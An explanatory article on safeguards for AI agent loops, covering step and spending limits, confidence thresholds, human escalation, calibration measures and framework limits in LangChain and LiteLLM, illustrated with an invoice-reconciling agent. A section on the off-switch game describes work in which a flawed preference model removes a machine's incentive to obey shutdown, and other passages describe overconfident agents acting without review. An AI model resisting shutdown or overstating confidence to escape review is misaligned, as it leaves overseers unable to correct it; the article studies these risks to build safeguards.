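# Bounded agent loops: iteration limits, confidence thresholds and human escalation as safeguards for autonomous systems

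## The agent loop and four ways to bound it

An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools for tasks such as searching a database, editing a file, running a program or sending a message. The model itself only writes text. When that text contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to everything the model has read so far, and calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop, and one pass through it is a step, which some software calls a turn or an iteration. A task may take three steps or three hundred, and usually nobody knows the number beforehand. This flexibility makes agents useful for open-ended work, but it also means that a run can go on too long, cost too much or repeat the same actions.

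Engineers bound the loop in four main ways. They limit the steps and money a run may use. They have the model estimate its probability of success, and let the agent act alone only if that estimate meets a confidence threshold. They escalate difficult decisions and stalled runs to a person. And they write rules for which errors are worth retrying and which must end the run. Unlike the other three, the confidence threshold depends on the model's assessment of itself, so it is only as reliable as that assessment.

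### An agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose a small company has an agent reconcile its invoices each month. The agent receives twelve supplier invoices. For each one it must find the bank payment that settled it and mark the pair as matched in the company's ledger. Its tools can search the bank record, write to the ledger, e-mail a supplier and make a payment. The core of the software looks like this:

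```
def reconcile(invoices):
    history = [instructions, invoices]
    while True:
        reply = model(history)
        if reply.tool_call is None:     # no tool request: the model has finished
            return reply.text
        result = run(reply.tool_call)
        history += [reply, result]
```

The variable `history` holds the whole text so far, and the model has no other memory of the run. The loop ends only at the `return` line, which the software reaches when the model replies without requesting a tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same design in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it writes its final message.

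Each of those calls sends the whole history again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), forty steps send 820,000 tokens in total and eighty steps send 3.24 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the text sent. Providers can reuse their computation on the repeated part, and according to Bolin the computation needed to run the model then grows only linearly. The total cost of a run that never ends still rises with every step.

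The closing message may never come. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agent projects for unbounded loops. They do not count this kind of exit as a bound, because the model's output controls it.

### Where step limits came from

The first limits had more to do with accuracy than with safety. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, a pattern that many later agents follow. The paper limited its agent, which searched Wikipedia for answers, to seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages, and five on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, because more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the correct runs on HotpotQA took seven steps, and only 1.33% of those on FEVER took five.

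When a run reached the step limit, it went to a fallback in which the model reasoned through the question many times without tools and the majority answer was used. On HotpotQA the combination got 35.1% right, against 27.4% for the agent alone and 33.4% for the fallback alone. Yao and colleagues also tried the reverse order, passing a question to the tool-using agent whenever the most common answer came up in fewer than half of the attempts. The 2022 work therefore already included a step limit, a handover and a sort of confidence threshold, though confidence was measured by agreement between attempts, not stated by the model. The agent also got stuck in loops, often repeating the same thought and action.

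*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem. To encourage tool use, it lets the model start a tool call whenever the marker that opens one is among the ten most likely next tokens. It allows only one call per input, so that the model cannot keep calling tools without ever producing an answer.

The wave of open-ended agents in 2023 made looping widely known. AutoGPT, an open-source program released that March, took a goal from its user, split it into subtasks and worked through them. Users found that it could repeat one subtask endlessly while they paid for each call. Its documentation warns that "continuous mode", which skips the user's approval of each action, "may cause your AI to run forever". Users can cap the number of cycles, but the cap is off by default.

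Newer systems still get stuck in loops. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data whose open model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished. The software around the model detects the repetition (no-progress detection) and inserts a nudge to write a summary. It did this 14 times, and the nudge ended the loop in 12 cases. The other two runs continued to the cap on calls, as did a simulated model that ignored every nudge, so a nudge needs a hard limit behind it. Fourteen cases with one open model are weak evidence of how often stronger models loop.

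### The loop with four safeguards

Here is the invoice agent again, with all four safeguards in place:

```
def reconcile(invoices, max_steps=40, max_cost=5.00, threshold=0.80):
    history, steps, cost = [instructions, invoices], 0, 0.00
    while steps < max_steps and cost < max_cost:      # step and spending limit
        reply = model(history)
        steps, cost = steps + 1, cost + reply.price
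        if has_consequences(reply) and reply.confidence < threshold:   # threshold
            reply = ask_person(history, reply)        # escalation
        if reply.tool_call is None:
            return reply.text
        try:
            result = run(reply.tool_call)
        except RecoverableError as error:             # let the model try again
            result = error
        except FatalError as error:                   # end the run
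            return hand_over(history, error)
        history += [reply, result]
    return hand_over(history, "limit reached")
```

The instructions now tell the model to state the probability that each reply is right. The function `has_consequences` is a plain list that includes ledger entries, e-mails, payments and the closing message, but not searches. `ask_person` asks a person to make one decision, and then the run continues. `hand_over` ends the run and passes on the saved history. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends that such a handover include the original goal, what the agent has done and tried, why it stopped, a suggested next step, and enough saved state to resume.

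The step and spending limit runs entirely outside the model, so nothing the model writes can alter the count. In an experiment on coding agents, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates telling the model about a limit from enforcing one. The experiment's controller counts tokens itself and blocks the next call if that call, with 512 tokens reserved for the reply, would exceed the cap. The cruder invoice code checks only what the run has already spent, so it can overshoot by the price of one call.

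A limit also has to cover any outer loop that runs the agent repeatedly. If another program restarts `reconcile` whenever it fails, a limit of forty steps per run doesn't limit the total number of steps. Hou and colleagues make the same point about an outer loop that keeps calling an inner agent with a turn limit.

The software, rather than the model, checks the type of error and picks the branch. After a recoverable error, however, the model chooses what to try next, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes agents that keep retrying a failed action without changing anything. The confidence threshold also depends on both, since the model produces the confidence score and the software compares it with 0.80. Escalation happens only when a limit, an error or a low confidence score triggers it, so it can be no more reliable than those triggers.

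Roitman lists five ways for a loop to end: a check confirms that the goal is met, the steps run out (typically after 20 to 50), the budget runs out, several steps in a row bring no progress, or a fatal error occurs. The invoice agent lacks two of these useful exits, because it doesn't detect a lack of progress and it accepts the model's closing message without a separate check that the goal is met.

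### One run

At step 5 the bank search times out. This is a recoverable error, so the software adds the error message to the history. The model requests the same search again, and this time it works.

At step 13 the agent has an invoice for $4,180 and a transfer to the same supplier for $4,810. The model proposes an e-mail asking the supplier to refund the difference and assigns the proposal a 60% chance of being right. That is below the threshold, so the proposal goes to a bookkeeper, who knows that the transfer also covered a second invoice for $630. The bookkeeper replaces the e-mail with a ledger entry, and the run continues.

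At step 17, the model wrongly matches an $890 invoice with a transfer that paid the previous month's identical bill. It assigns the match 95% confidence, and no safeguard is triggered.

The ninth invoice matches no payment in the bank record. From step 23, the model keeps searching under different spellings of the supplier's name, until the step limit ends the run at step 40 with $2.10 spent. The bookkeeper finds that the payment left from a different account, adds a note to the saved history, and restarts the run with twenty more steps. At step 47, the ledger rejects an entry because the agent's login has expired. Retrying can't fix that, so the software treats the error as fatal and hands the run over to a person. At that point nine invoices are marked "matched", one of them wrongly, and three are still open.

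### Four kinds of harm

Limits prevent wasted money better than they prevent other harms. Whatever the model writes, the run cannot cost more than five dollars plus the price of one call. No-progress detection would have stopped the run well before step 40. But a limit also cuts off runs that were about to succeed.

Repeated side effects are harder to contain. An agent could send a supplier the same reminder thirty times and stay within both limits, since an e-mail costs almost nothing. Comparing each request with earlier ones helps more. In the test setup of *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of tool use in mathematics, an agent gets at most 16 steps, and when it repeats an identical call, the software returns the stored result without running the tool again. This is safe for arithmetic. In an invoice agent, it would be useful for e-mails and payments but perhaps not for bank searches, where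 a repeated search may return a different result. Careless error rules can also cause repeated side effects. A payment request that times out may have gone through, in which case a retry pays the supplier twice.

The $890 mistake is an example of a third kind of failure, in which the agent delivers a wrong result as finished. Limits don't help here because such a run may be short and cheap, and no tool reports an error. The confidence threshold could catch the mistake, but only if the model reports low confidence. Otherwise, the result needs a check from outside the agent. In this case, a few lines of code would be enough to reject any ledger entry that uses one payment to settle two invoices.

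The last case is a single irreversible action. The survey's example is an agent that deletes the wrong file; for the invoice agent, it would be a large payment to the wrong account. A limit on the number of steps can't prevent this, because one step is enough to do the damage. A confidence threshold might, if the model reports low confidence before it acts. A permission prompt is more reliable because the software asks a person to approve every payment, however confident the model is. But the person then has to spend time and attention on every payment, including the correct ones.

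### How to measure stated confidence

Whether the two worst harms occur therefore depends a good deal on the probability of success that the model reports. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of that probability's quality. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so of the tasks to which an agent gives 80%, 80% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures.

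Take ten tasks to which an agent gives 80% each, and of which five succeed. Its overconfidence, the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives it for ten bins as

$$ECE = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(i)\,|o_i - e_i|$$

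where P(i) is the share of predictions in bin i, o_i the fraction of them that succeeded and e_i their average stated probability. Here all ten tasks fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.30. An average can hide one very bad bin, and for high-risk uses *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) points to the largest gap in any bin as the figure to watch. All these figures are estimates from a sample, which is why *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers to read the E as "estimated".

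The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The five successes contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the five failures 0.8² = 0.64 each, so the score is 0.34.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. If every task gets a stated probability of 80%, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is also 0.5.

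Two other agents, with the same five successes and five failures, show how far these measures can come apart:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten tasks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% for all ten tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% for successes, 65% for failures | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 1 |

A threshold depends first on discrimination, meaning that the agent states higher confidence for its good work than for its bad. The agent that always states 50% has perfect calibration, but no threshold can separate its good work from its bad. A threshold of 0.80 sorts every task correctly for the agent that states 95% or 65%, even though that agent has the worst ECE in the table. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold. A bookkeeper who sets it at 0.80 will expect work at that level to fail one time in five,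 but with the agent that gives every task 80%, it fails one time in two. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence in real agents too, in all three of the coding models it covers.

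## Theory of when to stop and when to hand over

The programmer of the invoice agent simply picked a confidence threshold of 0.80 and a limit of forty steps. Decision theory offers a way to calculate both from costs. The calculations are simple and show how much damage a wrong probability can do.

### The price of a mistake and the price of a review

Suppose a review costs c_l (the l stands for labour), a wrong action costs c_w, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting alone costs (1 − p)c_w on average, while a review always costs c_l. The agent should therefore escalate when

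$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, the only threshold that minimises expected cost is the value of p at which acting alone and requesting review have the same expected cost. Below that value acting alone costs more, and above it review does, so any other threshold assigns some cases to the worse choice. In practice, models follow their own thresholds, which vary widely.

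If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Acting alone costs $10 on average when the agent has a 90% chance of being right, twice the price of a review, but only $1 when that chance is 99%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake. The invoice agent's threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a mistake costs five times as much as a review, or $25. That may be about right for a ledger entry that someone can correct later. For a payment of $4,180 that the company cannot get back, the threshold is 1 − 5/4,180, or about 0.9988. A single threshold for ledger entries, e-mails and payments will therefore be too strict for some actions or too lax for others.

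A threshold of 0.9988 is also very hard to check. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.12%, the company would have to see about 2,500 payments in a row without a mistake. This is another reason to put a permission prompt on every large payment.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent overstates its chance of success by 38 points, a gap researchers have measured in a coding agent. It reports 95% when the true chance is 57%, so it meets the threshold and acts alone. The expected loss is then $43, while the review costs $5.

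DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias, whether the agent overstates or understates its confidence. At these prices, though, overstating is far more expensive. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated agent costs $4.88 per action in reviews and mistakes together. An agent that overstates by 38 points costs $12.10, more than twice the $5 it would cost to review everything. An agent that understates by 38 points never reaches 0.95, so all its actions go to review and it costs $5, only 12 cents more than the calibrated agent.

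A constant, known bias can be corrected by raising the threshold by the same amount. With a $5 review and a $20 error, the threshold should be 0.75, so an agent that overstates its confidence by ten points needs a threshold of 0.85 to send exactly the right cases to review. For the agent that overstates by 38 points, correcting a threshold of 0.95 gives 0.95 + 0.38 = 1.33, which no probability can reach. If that bias is constant, every action should go to a reviewer, because even a stated 100% means only a 62% chance of being correct.

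### From character recognition to selective prediction

This rule is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, asked when such a machine should refuse to identify a character. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with the optimal rules for two cases, a fixed penalty for each refusal and a cap on the share of refusals. In the fixed-penalty case, according to Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a model should predict only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for refusing. This is the handover rule above with the penalty for an error set to 1.

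Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate the error rate from the refusals alone. Cases exactly at a threshold of 0.95 are wrong 5% of the time. If loosening the threshold slightly lets through 100 more cases, about five of them will be wrong, and adding up the errors from such steps gives the total without checking any answers. But this works only if the agent's confidence scores are true probabilities. If the agent overstates its confidence by 38 points, about 43 of those 100 cases would be wrong, and one could not tell this from the number of refusals.

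Costs are often hard to specify in advance. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) instead examines the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a system decides itself, and risk, its average loss (here, the error rate) on those cases. Varying the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. This approach is usually called selective prediction.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the curve into a working method. Their algorithm takes a target error rate, sorts labelled examples by the network's confidence, and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error below the target. They tried it on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes with about 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to test it:

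| Target error rate | Coverage on new pictures | Error rate on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Cutting the error from about 5% to about 1% meant refusing roughly an additional one-sixth of the pictures. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, usually needs a similar assumption. This assumption is risky for an agent because its tasks may change from month to month.

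A company can start by setting a cost for each refusal, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage (the share of cases the agent accepts). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that in all three cases the best strategy is to accept cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and refuse those above it. Cases exactly at the threshold may have to be accepted at random with a set probability. A company that cannot put a cost on its mistakes can therefore base the threshold on how much time its bookkeeper has for review. If the agent makes 100 proposals a day and the bookkeeper can review 20, the 20 with the highest expected loss should go to review. When all mistakes cost the same, those are the 20 least likely to be right.

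### What a new threshold cannot repair

Picking out those twenty proposals requires only a ranking. Franc and colleagues show that a score is good enough for the best strategy if it puts the cases in the right order, and Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise require only a coherent ranking. If an agent is right 57% of the time when it reports 95% confidence and 96% of the time when it reports 99%, a threshold of 0.99 corrects for its overconfidence. A threshold can't correct for poor discrimination, because the order itself is wrong.

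The agent described earlier reports 80% confidence on all ten of its tasks and gets five right. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, any threshold above 0.80 sends every task to review at $5 each, while a threshold of 0.80 or lower lets every task through at an average cost of $50. Recalibrating the 80% to a true 50% changes neither cost. For the agent that reports 95% on its successes and 65% on its failures, a threshold of 0.95 sends only the failures to review, which lowers the average cost to $2.50 per task.

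Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real system falls short of a perfect ranking. If a system is right on a share a of all cases and decides a share c of them itself, the best possible accuracy on those cases is

$$\overline{acc}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A perfect confidence score would rank every task an agent gets right above every task it gets wrong. With such a score, an agent that is right 80% of the time could do 80% of its tasks alone without a mistake, or 90% of them with 89% accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: noise in the cases themselves, a model too weak for the task, wrong ranking, small samples, and practical faults such as data that have changed since training. Recalibrating the scores without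 changing their order does not reduce the ranking error, because the agent still accepts the same cases, whatever share of them it handles alone.

Their experiments with image classifiers support this. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's internal scores by one constant, made the stated probabilities much more accurate but barely reduced the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging changes the order. The experiments covered only images, and temperature scaling can also change the order slightly when there are several classes. But for an agent that reports a single number, the main point follows from logic alone.

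A bias that varies by type of action is easier to fix than a hopeless ranking. Suppose the invoice agent is well calibrated on e-mails but overstates its confidence by twenty points on ledger entries. A common threshold would then tolerate a higher chance of error on ledger entries than on e-mails. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The invoice agent could likewise have one threshold for e-mails and another for ledger entries, each based on a record of past mistakes.

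### Reviewers who can be wrong

Chow's analysis ends when the machine refuses to name a character, so it doesn't cover what happens when an agent hands a decision to a person, who may do worse than the agent. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call their approach to this problem learning to defer. In one of their examples, a model that detects melanoma is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every example.

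Mozannar and Sontag show that when all mistakes are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. The expert may have information that the model lacks, like the bookkeeper who knew that one transfer had paid two invoices.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds the price of the handover. There the reviewer is a stronger model, but the formula works for a person too. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes

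$$q - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

At the prices above, the threshold is again 0.95 for a perfect reviewer, but 0.85 for one who is right 90% of the time. With the second reviewer, an agent with a 90% chance of being right should act alone, at an expected loss of $10, because a review would cost $5 and still leave an expected loss of $10 from the reviewer's mistakes. The formula uses the same q for every case, but q varies in the melanoma example.

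### How long to keep trying

A step limit comes from a different calculation, an optimal stopping problem in which the agent must decide after every step whether another is worth taking. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

Suppose that 80% of tasks are solvable, that each step finishes a solvable task with probability 0.1, that success is worth $10, and that a step costs $0.20. Every unfinished step is a small piece of evidence that the task is one of the unsolvable ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the task is solvable after n unfinished steps is

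$$b_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9^n}{0.8 \times 0.9^n + 0.2}$$

The probability b_n starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.58 after ten unfinished steps and 0.33 after twenty. The next step is worth b_n × 0.1 × $10, or b_n dollars, so it pays as long as b_n is above 0.20. After 26 unfinished steps b_n is 0.205, and one more step is just worth taking. After 27 it is 0.189, and the agent should stop. The agent only needs to look one step ahead because b_n keeps falling while the task stays unfinished, so if the next step isn't worth its price, no later one will be.

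The choice of limit affects the average result as follows:

| Step limit | Tasks finished | Average cost | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | $1.44 | $3.77 |
| 20 | 70% | $2.21 | $4.82 |
| 27 | 75% | $2.59 | $4.95 |
| 40 | 79% | $3.18 | $4.71 |
| 80 | 80% | $4.80 | $3.20 |

Any limit from 20 to 40 steps comes within 25 cents of the best result, so a rough guess may be good enough. A limit is needed only because some tasks are unsolvable. If every task were solvable, each step would be worth $1 and cost 20 cents, so the agent should never stop before solving the task.

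Real runs violate this model's assumptions in several ways. An agent that must first read twenty files has almost no chance of finishing in its first twenty steps, so a rule that looks one step ahead would stop it immediately. Steps also cost more as the history grows, which is a reason for a lower limit. The model uses only the fact that the agent hasn't finished, but a step usually also gives evidence about progress, such as a passing test or the same error for the fifth time. Finally, the model counts every finish as a success, including a wrong one like the $890 match.

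Shaikh's model does use such signals. After each token, software updates the probability that a small model's answer will be right and decides whether to pass the task to a larger model. In a simulation, one rule compared only handing over immediately with letting the small model finish alone. It handed over 68% of cases, most of them at the first token, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A rule that also counted the value of waiting for more evidence handed over 40% and got 96.0% right, with less computation.

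The simulated signals were designed to fit the theory's assumptions, so these figures do not predict how real agents would perform. In a further test, Shaikh broke one of those assumptions by giving 30% of the failing cases signals that looked like success. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of handovers also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the misleading signals raised the software's confidence.

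Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule, which seems to contradict Rabanser and Papernot. But Shaikh measures how far the estimated probability is, case by case, from the best estimate the signals allow, and that distance includes ranking errors. Shaikh notes that a small expected calibration error doesn't prove that a score is safe, and recommends the Brier score, which also reflects discrimination.

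### From single steps to a whole run

A high chance of success at each step doesn't guarantee a high chance of success for the whole run. If a run has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and every step must succeed, the run succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

Independence makes a large difference here. If the failures always come together, so that a run goes wrong everywhere or nowhere, 99% of runs succeed. If instead every run contains exactly one failure, at a random step, each step is still right 99% of the time and no run ever succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point with two steps and a fair coin. When both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. When one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never does. Yet a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated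 for each step in both cases, and the product is always 25%. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact figure is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The chance that a longer run succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues looked for dependence between steps in real runs. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they found positive dependence in both models tested, and multiplying the average success rates made runs look less reliable than they were. On chains of questions, they found only weak positive dependence, in one of four conditions. So 0.37 may be too low for agents that act in an environment.

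If each step succeeds 99% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 100-step run about a 37% chance of success, but this calculation ignores repairs. An agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step and completes the run about 90% of the time. An agent that fixes nothing but reports 99.9% when its true rate is 99% would produce the same 90% estimate. Because overstating the rate by less than one percentage point per step can turn 37% into 90%, the product of an agent's own confidence scores is a poor guide to a long run.

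This affects the handover rule too. Twenty independent ledger entries, each with a 95% chance of being right, are all correct only 36% of the time. If each wrong entry costs $100, regardless of the others, the 0.95 threshold is still sound, since the expected loss of $100 equals the price of twenty reviews. But if a single wrong entry spoils the month's accounts, the company needs an estimate of the chance that the whole run is correct.

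Even a good estimate of a run's chance of failing is not enough to decide when a person should step in. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that opens the wrong file with one that sends an e-mail to the wrong recipient. The two runs may have the same chance of failing, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected value of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue.

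### The off-switch game

So far the agent has been unsure whether an action is correct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that is unsure whether a person wants the action at all. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is positive. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is then

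$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) \ge 0$$

The gain from leaving the decision to the person is never negative, and it is zero when the machine is certain whether U is positive or negative. So the machine has a reason to defer only when it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Suppose a proposed payment earns the company $20 with probability 0.9 and loses it $100 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $8 on average. Waiting for the bookkeeper's review is worth $18 before the cost of the review, because the bookkeeper blocks the bad payments. The $10 difference is the expected loss from a wrong action, as in the handover rule. If each review costs $5, waiting is better than acting whenever the probability of a good payment is below 0.95.

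The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the bookkeeper decides wrongly one time in ten and the machine gives a payment a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth $18.80 and waiting is worth $17.72, even if reviews are free. A machine with high enough confidence should then act without review.

The main objection is that the machine's uncertainty has to be of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) studies machines that infer human preferences from behaviour, and gives examples in which a programming error in the machine's model of those preferences removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. An overconfident agent has much the same fault, since it is sure of what the person wants and may be wrong. A machine that really knows what people want arguably has no need to ask them, but from the outside it may be hard to distinguish from one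 that is merely sure. Carey therefore argues for safeguards that depend on one small, verified module rather than on all of the machine's beliefs. The step counter in the invoice agent's loop is a modest example.

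## What agent software offers and what projects leave out

The agent loop in the invoice example is written by hand, but many developers use a framework, which supplies the loop and leaves them to add tools and instructions. The popular frameworks also offer limits on the loop, which differ in what they count and how they end a run. Some developers leave these limits out or put them around the wrong loop. Hou and colleagues searched thousands of projects for such mistakes.

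### What each limit counts

The company LangChain publishes open-source software for building agents. According to LangChain's *Agents*, an agent built with the function `create_agent` runs until the model gives a final output or the run reaches an iteration limit. That limit comes from LangGraph, a lower-level package that represents an agent as a graph. One node calls the model, another runs the tools, and the edges determine which node runs next.

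LangGraph counts super-steps. In each one, it runs every node that is due. The default limit is 25 super-steps, according to both LangChain's JavaScript documentation and *recursion_limit*, a page of its Python reference. One step of the agent loop normally takes two super-steps, one for the model call and one for the tools. A limit of 25 therefore stops the invoice agent after twelve model calls, and forty steps would need a limit of 80.

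Parallel tool calls complicate the count. In the LangChain forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a limit of 50. A reply based on the source code explained that the model had requested its tools in about 16 batches and that LangGraph runs each batch as one super-step, so the run used only about 33 to 35 super-steps.

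Extra code can use up the limit too. LangChain lets developers attach middleware, which runs at set points in the loop. A piece of middleware that runs before or after each model call takes a super-step every time, while one that runs at the start or end of the run takes a single super-step. The forum reply derives the largest number of model calls, N, that fits under a limit L:

$$N \le \frac{L - s}{m + 2}$$

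Here m is the number of pieces of middleware that run around each model call, and s is the number that run once. With a limit of 25 and no middleware, N is 12. With one piece at the start of the run and one before each model call, N drops to 24/3 = 8. Adding a little logging may therefore make the agent fail on tasks it used to finish.

Other frameworks set limits in units closer to the steps of the loop. According to Hou and colleagues, the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds a maximum number of turns, and CrewAI caps iterations. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, can stop a conversation after a maximum number of turns or when a test detects a closing message, but only the maximum is a hard limit.

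The number in the code may also differ from the limit in force. In *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached”*, a developer's agent stopped at 25 despite a configured limit of 100. A reply suggested that other software had overridden the setting when it started the agent, but a search of the most likely program's code found no override. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a check that rejects any value below 25 and uses the next setting or the default instead, because a lower limit would break valid runs. A cautious developer who sets a limit of 10 therefore gets a higher one. Developers can find the real limit by running the agent with a simulated model that never finishes, like the one in RADAgent's tests.

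### What happens at the limit

LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds its limit, and the program that started the run doesn't get the partial work back. Side effects remain, so if the invoice agent stops this way, its entries stay in the ledger but the history that explains them may be gone. If the agent then starts over, it could e-mail the same supplier again.

The reply to nirgi gives several ways to avoid this. The program can keep a copy of the agent's state as LangGraph streams it after each super-step. It can use a checkpointer, which saves every state so the run can resume later under a higher limit. Or it can add a stricter limit that ends the run cleanly before LangGraph raises its error.

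LangChain offers stricter limits of this kind as optional middleware. Its *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls in one run or across all the runs of a conversation. At the limit, it adds a message explaining what happened and ends the run normally, unless the developer has set it to raise an error. Counting across runs is useful when another program keeps restarting the agent in the same conversation, because a restart doesn't reset the count.

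A similar limit counts tool calls, but by default it doesn't stop the run. According to LangChain's reference, it blocks further calls with an error message and leaves the model to end the run. This limits the use of an expensive tool but doesn't bound the loop. If the model keeps calling the blocked tool, every step still costs money until another limit stops the run.

The source code of LangChain's older `AgentExecutor`, as reproduced by Supermodel Tools, sets a default limit of 15 iterations and warns that removing it "could lead to an infinite loop". At the limit, the default `early_stopping_method` returns a fixed string instead of an error. In LangChain's own copy of the code, that string is "Agent stopped due to iteration limit or time limit." It appears in the output field, where a real answer would be, so a program that doesn't check for it could save it as the result.

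| Limit | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph recursion limit | Super-steps in a run | 25 | Raises an error |
| LangChain model-call limit | Model calls in a run or conversation | No limit | Ends with a message, or raises an error |
| LangChain tool-call limit | Tool calls in a run or conversation | No limit | Blocks the tool and continues, ends the run, or raises an error |
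| LangChain `AgentExecutor` | Iterations in a run | 15 | Returns a fixed sentence |

None of these outcomes shows why the run was so long. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives the example of two nodes that lead to each other forever, but notes that a complex graph may reach the default limit naturally. It advises developers to look for a cycle if they don't expect a long run, and to raise the limit, for example to 1,000, if the graph is complex. If a complex graph also contains an endless cycle, raising the limit from 25 to 1,000 makes the run cost at least forty times as much.

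The forum reply suggests that developers set the limits on model and tool calls according to what the task needs. It suggests setting LangGraph's own limit at five to ten times the largest number of super-steps they expect, so that this limit only has to catch bugs.

### Limits on money and time

Steps vary in price, so a cap on their number doesn't set a maximum cost. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes agents' requests on to model providers, can cap both the number of model calls and the spending. Its *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives the example of an agent limited to 25 calls and $5 per session. LiteLLM adds the price of each call to the session's total after the call finishes, and checks the total before the next one. If the total is over the budget, LiteLLM refuses the next call and returns an error.

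Like the invoice code, this can overshoot slightly. In the documentation's example, the session ends at $5.0032. The overshoot could be larger if an agent makes several calls at once, because they might all pass the check before LiteLLM adds the price of any of them.

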